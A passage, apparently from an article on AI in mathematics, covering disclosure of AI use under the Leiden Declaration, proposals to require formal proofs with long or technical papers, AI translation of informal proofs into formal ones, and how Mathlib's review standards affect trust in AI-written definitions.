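| An expert-level talk before publication | Proposed | Understanding | Correct results that stay unpublished |
| Two years and general acceptance | In force, for one set of prizes | Credit, understanding | Prompt recognition |

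Riehl's rule works only if authors follow the Leiden Declaration's rule and disclose their use of AI, but it gives them a reason not to, since a journal could then demand a formal proof. Tao thinks covert use is the outcome to avoid "at all costs". A journal could remove that incentive by asking for a formal proof with every long or technical paper, whether or not AI was used. Capucci expected something like this to become normal. Baez dreaded it, because he finds computer syntax dull and fears that having to use it would drive out young mathematicians who feel the same. Mike Shulman suggested a compromise in which people go on writing in ordinary language and an AI system translates their proofs into formal ones. That looked speculative in November 2025 but is now realistic, although someone would still have to check that the translation matches what the author meant.

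Mathlib's standards can also make theorems outside the library harder to trust. For example, Axiom's classification theorem relies on AI-written definitions of the sporadic groups because Mathlib had none. Reviewers could give priority to the definitions that important theorems need for their statements, and let the kernel check the proofs. Lowering Mathlib's standards would not solve the problem, since definitions that nobody has carefully checked are no safer inside the library.
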